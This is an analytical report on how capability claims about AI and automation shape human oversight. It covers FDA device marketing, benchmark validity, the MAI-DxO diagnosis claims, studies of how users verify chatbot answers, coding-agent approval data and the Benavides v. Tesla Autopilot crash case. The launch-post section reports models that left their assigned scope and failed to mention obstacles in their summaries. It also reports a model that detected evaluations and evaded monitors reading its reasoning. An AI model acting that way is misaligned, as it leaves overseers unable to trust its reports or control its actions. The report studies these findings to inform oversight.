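The public record is better for medical AI because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the devices it clears. Researchers can compare a product's marketing with the use the agency reviewed. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, found "significant discrepancy" between the two. The reviewers could only sample devices by hand, and many companies released marketing material only to potential buyers who asked for a demonstration. The reviewers stressed that they were not suggesting the devices were unsafe. A device may work well for a use outside its clearance, but a doctor would be wrong to assume that the FDA had examined that use.

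Even marketing that matches the clearance may tell a doctor less than it seems to. Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but does not have to show in advance that it is effective in clinical use. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives the figures in its title. A company can truthfully call such a device "FDA-cleared", but many people probably read the term as a statement about accuracy.

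Disclaimers do not always clarify a product's intended use. *How AI should be used in radiology* examined the intended-use statements of 139 commercial products. Fifty-six included disclaimers, and the researchers flagged 13 of those as contradicting the product's claim. The statement for one chest-scan tool presents it as helping the user "confirm the absence or presence of lesions", then adds that it "does not directly generate any diagnosis or potential findings". A radiologist cannot tell from this statement how much to rely on the tool when it marks nothing on a scan.

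### How a true score can mislead

A benchmark score can be correct and still mislead if the test does not measure what its name suggests. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues' *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language-model benchmarks. One requirement is content validity: the tasks should cover all the important aspects of the ability. Another is that scores should correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities but not on tests of different ones.

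*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. Several benchmarks are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, so their scores should show some agreement. If they ranked models very differently, a buyer who heard that a model led on one would learn little about its mathematical reasoning.

CaseHOLD, a legal benchmark, gives a model a passage from a court opinion and five possible descriptions of what a cited case decided, one of which is always right. In real research, the right authority is often missing, so the test leaves out part of the job. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) therefore replaced the right answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions with a similar one from another case, and added "none of these" as an option to every question.

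On the original test, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly 88.2% of the time. When the right answer was missing, it still picked one of the wrong ones 37.8% of the time. The other five text-generating models did so more often, up to 85.6% of the time for GPT-4o-mini. A lawyer who read only the 88.2% score could not tell how often the model picks a wrong authority when the right one is missing. Demir mostly tested inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest current models may do better.

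Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, picked a wrong holding in only 30.1% of those cases, but it also chose "none of these" in 26.2% of cases where the right answer was available. An accuracy score counts these two errors equally. Demir argues that it should not, because a wrong citation can reach a court, while an unnecessary "none" means one more lookup for the lawyer.

People who see a model succeed at one task also expect it to succeed at tasks that nobody tested. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people who saw what a model got right or wrong and then judged where else it would succeed. People generalised in predictable ways, but models do not fail in the ways people expect. As a result, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker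 ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences.

A made-up example shows how a more capable model can leave its users worse off. A weak model can do 50 of 100 tasks. Its users have seen it fail, so they give it only the 40 that look safest, and it gets 39 right. A stronger model can do 90 of the tasks. Its users are impressed and give it all 100, so it gets ten wrong. If each success saves $10 and each mistake costs $200, the weak model saves its users $190 and the stronger one costs them $1,100. The stronger model is better at the work, and the entire loss comes from users' choices about what to delegate.

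Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise from individual answers. People may generalise in a similar way from an announcement that a model has passed a difficult exam, but that is an extrapolation. People have also had two more years to learn where AI models fail.

AI models still perform unevenly. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that 23 models explained the law better than they referred people to local services, and that their referrals met only 30% to 50% of the criteria. A tenant who gets a clear and correct explanation of eviction law has no obvious reason to doubt the legal-aid referral that comes with it.

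### Microsoft's medical announcement

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) is a good test of how much a user can learn from a strong and accurate claim. It accompanied a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, debate possible diagnoses and choose one.

The 304 hardest cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The comparison group were generalist physicians. Park (2026), in a Korean report for iNews24, gives their results both with and without textbooks and internet searches.

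| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 61 points |
| Journal cases, physicians with references | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| Emergency-department cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

One could therefore describe the same system as nearly four times, 2.3 times or 1.7 times as accurate as doctors. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, an earlier announcement by King and Nori (2025), reported a score of 85% on the journal cases, "more than four times higher" than a group of experienced physicians. The AI's score has hardly changed since. How impressive it looks depends a good deal on whether the doctors could look things up, as they can at work.

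The comparison also depends on which doctors took part. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, notes that specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, but the comparison used only generalists working alone. Syzov also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that Microsoft's panel added a further gain. A hospital running the same panel on a weaker model would therefore probably not reach 83%.

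Some of these qualifications disappeared from headlines as the news spread. Revell's (2026) headline, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, kept both "generalist" and "complex". But the full headline of IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) compared the system with "real doctors", and the summary, not the headline, mentioned the generalists and the simulation.

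A doctor can reasonably conclude that on difficult written cases, where information arrives step by step, this system finds the right diagnosis far more often than a generalist working alone. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* questioned whether the 2025 version, which could identify rare diseases, would also recognise common ones. The emergency cases suggest that the system does, though its advantage there was smaller, mainly because the physicians did better.

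The doctor cannot conclude that the system will be right 83% of the time in a clinic, where patients may leave out a symptom or describe it badly, and most have common complaints. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not show how patients would fare. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should provide better evidence on outcomes.

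For oversight, it matters more what a supervising doctor would do with the 17% of cases the system gets wrong. Suppose the doctor is a generalist with references who is right on 36% of cases, whether or not the system is. Over 100 cases, overruling the system at every disagreement would correct about six of its 17 errors but introduce about 53 new ones among the 83 cases it got right.

The cases the system gets wrong are probably harder for doctors too, so overruling it would help even less often. If the claim holds in the clinic, a doctor's own first opinion is therefore a poor check on this system for cases like these. Something independent of both the doctor and the system, such as a confirmatory test or a specialist's view, would be a better check. The doctor should rely on the system more than before but still needs a way to find its mistakes, which a headline accuracy figure cannot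 provide.

### Launch posts and system cards

Developers of general-purpose models usually describe a new release in both a launch post for customers and a more detailed system card. In launch posts, they sometimes tell users directly that they can rely on the model more. In its September 2026 post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told readers they could give the model tasks with greater confidence because it better understood what users wanted. In the Lithuanian version, OpenAI went further than in the Hindi one, adding that users could rely on Astra's decisions.

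OpenAI supported this by giving models difficult or impossible tasks and recording whether they went outside their assigned scope. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, and people supervising agents have good reason to worry less if their main concern is an agent touching files it shouldn't.

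But staying within scope is only one part of making good decisions, since an agent can stay inside its assigned folder and still write a faulty calculation. The test supports less checking of where the agent went, but by itself gives no reason to check its calculations less. Content validity matters here too, because the invitation to rely on the model covered more than the accompanying test measured.

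OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made an even broader claim. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence, though he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Someone reviewing the model's work could agree or disagree with him without learning which parts of that work to check.

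Launch posts can also disclose limits that affect how well people can check a model's work. OpenAI's November 2026 post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. It also said that instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

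That disclosure is valuable because many people supervise an agent mainly by reading its closing summary. If the summary doesn't mention the missing file, even a careful reader will miss the problem unless they open the work itself or ask specifically what the agent could not do. People who use the model without the Codex instructions need the disclosure most.

The system card for the same release describes problems that ordinary users could do little about. Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 review quotes its findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The first finding affects how much readers should trust the other scores, because a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Someone who read only the favourable results would not know to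 allow for this.

One release cannot show what developers usually do. Medical AI is again easier to study because its devices have public summaries, and *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reviewed those for every AI device on the FDA's list up to August 2024. Nobody seems to have counted how often language-model developers publish error rates for particular tasks, such as summarising a contract or reconciling two spreadsheets. Such a count would be feasible because the system cards and launch posts are public.

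There is even less evidence about who reads system cards. Far more people probably see the launch post, and still more see only a headline, but this is a guess. Developers could publish how many people open each document, but those counts would not show whether a reader reached the page on omitted obstacles or started opening the files afterwards.

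## How people check AI outputs in everyday use

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves how much to check an AI's output, and no researcher assigns them a description of the tool first. Surveys, browsing records and chat logs give some idea of how much they check. This evidence cannot isolate the effect of a capability claim, but it can test whether people who think better of an AI check its work less, which the effect depends on.

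### Two studies that disagree about trust

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) directly recorded how people checked a chatbot's answers in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the greatest plant diversity after Brazil. Each question came with the chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were correct. Participants could message the chatbot, press a button for a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They earned £0.10 for each correct answer on top of an hourly rate.

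Most participants either always checked or never did. Eighty-two visited a non-AI website for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. People were about as likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. They were somewhat more likely to do so if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but their general trust in chatbots was a much stronger predictor. By a rough conversion of the reported figures, someone with average trust would visit a non-AI website for a little over half the questions, and someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher would do so for a little over a third.

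Yazan and colleagues describe this as an effect of existing trust, but they measured trust at the end of the session. By then, participants who had looked up all six answers had probably seen other sources contradict the chatbot several times, which gave them a reason to doubt it that participants who had looked up none didn't have. So low trust may have led people to check, but checking may also have lowered their trust. The trust questions were about chatbots in general, which should reduce this problem but cannot remove it. One participant explained their distrust by writing that chatbots "were mostly wrong", which sounds like something they learned during the experiment.

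In Pyae's survey of frequent chatbot users, by contrast, general trust was almost unrelated to double-checking. About 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, while 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers. Pyae argues that checking is a routine that people keep up whether or not they trust the system. When asked which outputs they always verify, 68% chose factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas, which fits a routine based on the type of content.

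But the near-zero correlation depends on five respondents who gave the same answer to all ten rating questions and may have been clicking through without reading. Leaving them out moves the correlation from 0.01 to −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.28 to 0.04. Pyae treats this as the same null result, and it is still not statistically significant, but it is consistent with a modest tendency among trusting users to check less.

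| | Yazan and colleagues | Pyae |
|---|---|---|
| People | 199 paid online participants | 153 frequent users, mostly students |
| Measure of trust | Four questions, asked after the task | One question |
| Measure of checking | Websites visited | One question about double-checking |
| Correlation between the two | Roughly −0.45 (calculated from the reported model) | 0.01, or −0.12 without the five respondents |

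Noise could explain part of the gap. If half the variation in the answers to each of Pyae's questions were noise, a true correlation of −0.45 would be measured as about −0.23. That figure is outside the range for Pyae's full sample but inside the range for the smaller one.

The studies also counted different things as checking. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is sure could truthfully tell Pyae that they double-check, but the browsing records would show no visit to an outside source. In Yazan's experiment, more trusting participants visited fewer outside websites but were more likely to message the chatbot. A survey question covering both kinds of checking could easily show no relationship with trust. If this is right, trust affects where people check more than whether they feel they have checked.

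The browsing records are better evidence about outside checking because they don't depend on memory, but they probably overstate how much people check in ordinary life. Participants knew the extension was recording them, every answer had a search button below it, and most people who opened the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension.

### Whether the checks helped

Participants who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, which is less surprising given that Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict. One asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The study counted 2009, for France, as correct, but the researchers acknowledge that Estonia gave internet access a legal basis in 2000, so a careful searcher could easily have settled on the wrong year. In the checking rule, d was close to zero for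 these questions, and it is probably much higher for a case citation or a train time.

Trust made participants more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no detectable effect overall. So skipping outside checks does not seem to have made trusting participants less accurate overall, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time.

People who consulted other AI tools scored higher, but a given participant did no better on the questions where they used such tools more. The higher scores therefore probably reflect differences between participants rather than any benefit from the tools. Participants who knew more about AI were also better at spotting the chatbot's wrong answers, although they did not check more often.

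### Confidence in an AI on a particular task

General trust may be the wrong belief to measure, since capability claims are often about specific tasks. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. People reported thinking less critically on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more critically where they had more confidence in themselves.

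The second result fits the checking rule. An experienced accountant can check an AI's tax calculation faster than a novice and is more likely to notice an error. The result also suggests that exaggerated claims are most dangerous to people working outside their own field, who may have high confidence in the AI and little in themselves.

Critical thinking in this survey included setting goals, refining prompts and checking answers against sources, so the result is only partly about oversight. People also find it hard to report on their own thinking. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses an AI's text unedited may have considered it carefully first. Participants gave other reasons for thinking less critically, including time pressure and the view that critical thinking was not part of their job.

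### What people say they check, and why

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI system at least once a month. The polling company YouGov ran the survey in May 2025. Only 39 people said they never verified the system's answers, and only 14 said they always did. The other 94.7% said they sometimes did, but they may not have checked much. The survey listed seven kinds of check, including discussing the topic with a friend, and someone who occasionally did one of them would probably count.

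The most common checks were searching online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what other people had said. Respondents mostly checked because they wanted accurate information for themselves (58.5%) or to be sure before passing it on (52.2%). About 39% said high stakes prompted them to check. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume AI answers are accurate until proven otherwise.

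About four in five users had received an inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, and this first-hand evidence that AI makes mistakes may encourage checking. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria for *Alignment Debt* (2025). Among those who had trouble with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. The causation could also run the other way, because people who check more discover more errors.

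Oyemike and colleagues note that most commercial models learn mainly from English and Western text. A developer's headline score may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model answers questions about, for example, Kenyan land law, and people who ask such questions may have more reason to check the answers than the score suggests.

### What chat records show

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined how users replied to AI answers. They collected 489,283 answers and the replies to them from conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release, and had an AI model classify the replies. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to something checkable. In 28.7% of those, the user asked for support (for example, "What is your source?") or disputed the answer.

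This is not an estimate of how often people check, because the records leave out anyone who looked up the answer elsewhere or read it and left without replying. They also include people who disputed an answer because they already knew it was wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot to confirm its own answer may only get the same mistake again.

Users questioned or disputed answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, they did so more than 70% of the time. Conversations that opened with a request for technical help were the most likely to be in that group (14.0%), followed by those seeking information (12.4%) and those about writing (5.2%). One likely reason is that users find out quickly when a suggested fix doesn't work, but get no such clear signal when a paragraph is weak.

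Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of that gap reflects differences between conversations. Within a conversation, the estimates ranged from about 3 points less likely to 8 points more likely, depending on the method. Yazan's experiment produced a similar all-or-nothing pattern, but chat records cannot show whether the user, the task or the model made a conversation more contentious.

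Many answers also gave users little to check. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the answers, but web addresses in only 1.33%. The true share of appeals is probably nearer 21%, because about a third of the detected cases in a spot check were mistakes. The 1.33% may be too low, because the released records may have lost some links, but the gap is still large. A user who reads that "studies show" something, with no study named, has to find the evidence alone, which makes checking harder.

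### How programmers supervise coding agents

Coding agents leave a more detailed record of oversight because the software logs each approval. When Anthropic collected its first set of figures, its agent, Claude Code, asked permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

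Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions could rise without anyone watching more closely, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. In 17% of interruptions, the user stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, not because it had made an error. People who reach 750 sessions have also chosen to keep using the product, so they may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

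Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest agent turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. This is weak evidence against launch announcements having a large and immediate effect on how long people leave an agent alone. It is weak because a seven-day average can hide a small jump, and the length of a turn also depends on the task and the agent's speed.

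Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In Pyae's survey, 67% of respondents said they preferred to confirm or approve a chatbot's actions before it did anything automatically. They were mostly students rather than working programmers, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that people who say they prefer oversight exercise it.

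The 97% approval rate alone isn't enough to confirm Anthropic's suggestion that many users approve requests reflexively. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve the same share. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that people read them more carefully either, since someone may reject a sound plan because they want something different. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of manual approval.

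### When an organisation stands behind the tool

Many people use an AI system that their employer, hospital or airline has chosen, and that organisation's name may affect how much they check the answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the research on this situation in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking) from verification and reliance. Nearly all of the 18 studies in their main comparison examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. When people relied on the AI less, researchers often inferred that they had become more sceptical or checked more.

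Blanchard and colleagues argue that an organisation's marketing can suppress the scepticism its disclaimers are meant to create. If a bank promotes an assistant as reliable or already vetted, customers may treat its answers as checked. This is plausible, but none of the 18 studies varied whose name was on the tool, and Blanchard and colleagues describe the effect of a branded interface as understudied.

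An endorsement could reduce checking without changing anyone's view of the AI's accuracy. A nurse may have no opinion about how often a language model is right and still assume that someone at the hospital has tested this one. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed made a similar assumption when a chatbot expressed high confidence, taking it to mean that "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." A hospital's logo might suggest even more strongly that someone has already checked.

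Relying on an endorsement can be sensible. In the earlier $200 example, a user spent $595 testing whether a tool's error rate was below the break-even point. A firm with 100 users could run that test once, on its own documents, for about $6 per user. Its endorsement would then be better evidence than the developer's claim. But if the firm has only repeated the developer's figure, staff who treat its endorsement as a second opinion are counting the same claim twice.

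Deployers can also require people to approve an AI's work, but that does not ensure that anyone reads it. For *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built CoSLR, which helps researchers write literature reviews and requires them to approve its output at several stages. After a short video tutorial and about 15 minutes of use, 63 people rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two chose 4 or 5 out of 5, another 22 chose the midpoint and 19 chose 1 or 2.

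Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third of the participants would accept text without verifying it, but they asked participants about trust and did not observe whether anyone checked. A person can trust a summary and still read the paper before citing it. Participants who expected the system to save more time also tended to trust its unchecked output more (a correlation of 0.30), although none had completed a full review with it. Both answers may partly reflect participants' general attitude to AI before they tried the system.

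### Why these correlations cannot settle the question

Suppose one tool is right on 98% of tasks, another is right on 90%, and both developers report these figures honestly. People who use the first tool will learn from experience that it is better, so they will trust it more and check it less. In a survey of both groups, stronger claims would go with more trust and less checking even if nobody had read them, because a better model leads to both a stronger claim from the developer and more justified trust from users.

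The same problem affects comparisons over time. Anthropic reports that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have intervened less because they had heard that the models were improving, but they also had less to correct.

These surveys do not show whether users' beliefs about AI came from advertising, news, colleagues or personal experience, so researchers cannot use them to link checking to capability claims. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not explain where trust comes from. In their data, frequent chatbot users trusted chatbots more (a correlation of 0.33), and one participant wrote that using ChatGPT throughout the day led them to "kind of blindly trust it". This suggests that experience increases trust, but people who already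 trust chatbots also have more reason to use them. Asking people directly would help a little, although few could say how much an advertisement they saw years ago shaped their opinion.

People may overstate how much they check AI outputs because checking sounds responsible. The surveys give higher figures than the chat records, but they measure different behaviour, so the gap does not show how much people exaggerate. Yazan's experiment allows a partial comparison between what participants said and what they did. When the researchers asked afterwards how participants had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only 33 described checking every answer, although 82 had visited an outside website on every question. People can evidently under-report checking too. However, the question did not ask how often they had checked, so the answers are a poor test of the surveys that did.

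The best observational evidence would come from cases where a company changed its claims about a product but not the product itself. For example, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra encouraged reliance more strongly in Lithuanian than in Hindi. OpenAI could compare how often users in the two languages reviewed the model's work before and after the launch. The effect of one sentence might be too small to detect. But companies also rename products, rewrite help pages and correct advertised error rates without changing the model. They could use their usage logs to see whether people then checked more or less.

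## Court cases and incidents in which a claim came before a failure to check

In court cases, people sometimes explain under oath what they believed about a system just before it failed. A case shows that a capability claim weakened oversight only if the evidence establishes what the developer claimed, that the user knew of the claim, and that the user checked less because of it. On these points, a judge's finding is much stronger evidence than a lawyer's argument.

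### The crash in Key Largo

The best-documented case is *Benavides v. Tesla*. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo. He had switched on Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, and then pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

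The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alert nor braked. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash, with only a visual alert. McGee accepted that if he had been looking, he would have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He clearly failed to supervise the car, but it is harder to establish why.

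### What McGee expected, and why

McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. He expected it to stop for a parked car. "I trusted the technology too much," he told the jury (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*).

McGee also testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, that he was responsible for it at all times, and that it would not respond to stop signs. These beliefs can coexist, as they did among the Maryland drivers who trained on "AutonoDrive". Judge Beth Bloom wrote that a juror could see him as a ship's captain who accepted responsibility for the voyage but thought his first mate could largely handle it.

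The source of McGee's confidence is less clear. Tesla had released a commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. The judge found no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard any of Musk's statements about the car. McGee said his beliefs came from information about the car, and that he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website. One of the videos showed drivers using the car hands-free.

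So Tesla's marketing may have influenced McGee, but probably through product videos rather than the statements that made headlines. This is plausible because the Maryland drivers who saw a successful demonstration were the slowest to retake the wheel. But McGee had also owned the car for three months, and he may have come to trust it because it usually drove well.

Even the plaintiffs' experts could not say what McGee would have done in another car. Mary Cummings believed that he had grown complacent and felt the car would make up for his lapses, although he had not testified to that. She conceded that it would be speculative to say he would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. She also had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users, although the IIHS telephone survey had suggested that it did. Alan Moore, another plaintiffs' expert, acknowledged that phones distract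 drivers in all kinds of cars. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

### The warnings McGee received

| Warning | When it appeared | What McGee did |
|---|---|---|
| Use Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, only if willing to pay close attention | Before he first used it | Accepted it and turned the function on |
| Keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over | Every time he engaged Autosteer | Still drove inattentively at times |
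| Audible warnings about inattention | Throughout his ownership, including five on the final drive | Ignored enough of them to receive 23 "strikeouts" in three months |
| Cruise control will not brake | About 66 seconds before the crash | Kept pressing the accelerator |
| Several pages of warnings in the owner's manual | Available on the touchscreen | Never read them |

A strikeout disabled Autopilot only until the driver put the car in park and then back into drive, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. McGee often did this. On the final drive, he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

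The crash is hard to explain as a single careless moment, because McGee's strikeouts show that he had been neglecting supervision for months. It is unclear from them whether he overestimated Autopilot or was an inattentive driver in any car. The strikeouts may even have increased his confidence, if he kept looking away and nothing went wrong.

The manual warned that depending on automatic emergency braking to avoid a collision, as the driver did, could cause serious injury or death. The plaintiffs cited his testimony that he would probably still have expected the car to stop even if he had read the warning. The judge considered the messages on the car's screen closer to instructions than warnings, because they did not mention the danger of ignoring them.

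### What the jury decided

In June 2025, Judge Bloom dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim, which bore most directly on whether Tesla's statements caused the crash. Under Florida law, people bringing such a claim must have relied on the false statement themselves, and the two victims had not. The judge let the jury consider whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

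Those claims did not require proof that McGee had heard any particular statement. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn of an obvious danger, but the legal test is whether a reasonable person would find the danger obvious. The judge therefore treated Musk's statements as evidence of what ordinary consumers might believe, and wrote that whether McGee knew of them was irrelevant to this test. This is a sensible way to judge a warning meant for everyone, but it does not establish whether the statements affected McGee.

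In August 2025, the jury found McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts total compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. The verdict was the first by a federal jury on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

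The percentages divide responsibility for the crash and don't measure how much of it marketing caused. The plaintiffs had argued that Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers poorly, and failed to brake or warn of the collision, and that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that nobody could tell which of these theories the jury had accepted. A juror could have held Tesla responsible only because the car let McGee use Autopilot on Card Sound Road.

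Tesla also objected to how many of Musk's statements the jury heard. The judge had allowed his statements about Autopilot in general but not those about future or fully self-driving cars, and Tesla accused the plaintiffs' lawyers of repeatedly ignoring that limit. It argued that none of the statements promised a feature the 2019 car lacked, and that Musk had cautioned that Autopilot did not account for stop signs.

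Tesla says the judge concluded at the close of evidence that Musk's statements could not justify punitive damages, because McGee had never heard them and they had not caused the crash. If so, the ruling rejected a direct link between the statements and the crash, but it did not rule out an effect from the videos McGee probably watched or from a reputation that the statements had helped to create.

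In February 2026, Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supported Tesla, arguing in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that everyone knows distracted driving is dangerous. The appeal is pending, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

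### What crash investigators found

Federal investigators have examined many more Autopilot crashes than juries have. According to Judge Bloom's order, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a fatal 2016 crash and then urged carmakers to limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also recommended better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. The board's chair said operators can become complacent when a highly automated system seems very reliable.

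The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, later found that drivers in the Autopilot crashes it reviewed were not engaged enough, and that the system's warnings did not adequately hold their attention. Drivers reacted late or not at all in crashes involving every version of Tesla's hardware. These findings are good evidence that oversight was failing in these crashes, but weaker evidence of why, since any driver could become inattentive in a car that does most of the driving and requires little input.

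NHTSA criticised the name "Autopilot", saying it suggests that drivers are not in control and may lead them to trust the automation too much. That inference is reasonable, but the agency put more emphasis on the mismatch between how much driving the system did and how weak the controls on its use were, which drivers would face even if they had never seen a Tesla advertisement.

Tesla responded with a voluntary recall, and NHTSA then opened a second investigation into whether the recall was adequate, noting 20 further crashes. Tesla still did not restrict Autopilot to the types of road it was designed for.

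Judge Bloom also cited a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Even 7% would be a serious problem for a product on public roads. But McGee knew his car was not self-driving, so the survey would have missed his kind of mistake.

Counting every crash involving Autopilot as a case of overreliance would exaggerate the problem, because some probably have little to do with trust. A Tesla driver who hit a Texas family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame.

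### California's ruling on Tesla's names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla over its use of the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in marketing, and over a statement on its website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the cars could not operate autonomously when Tesla published those words, and still cannot.

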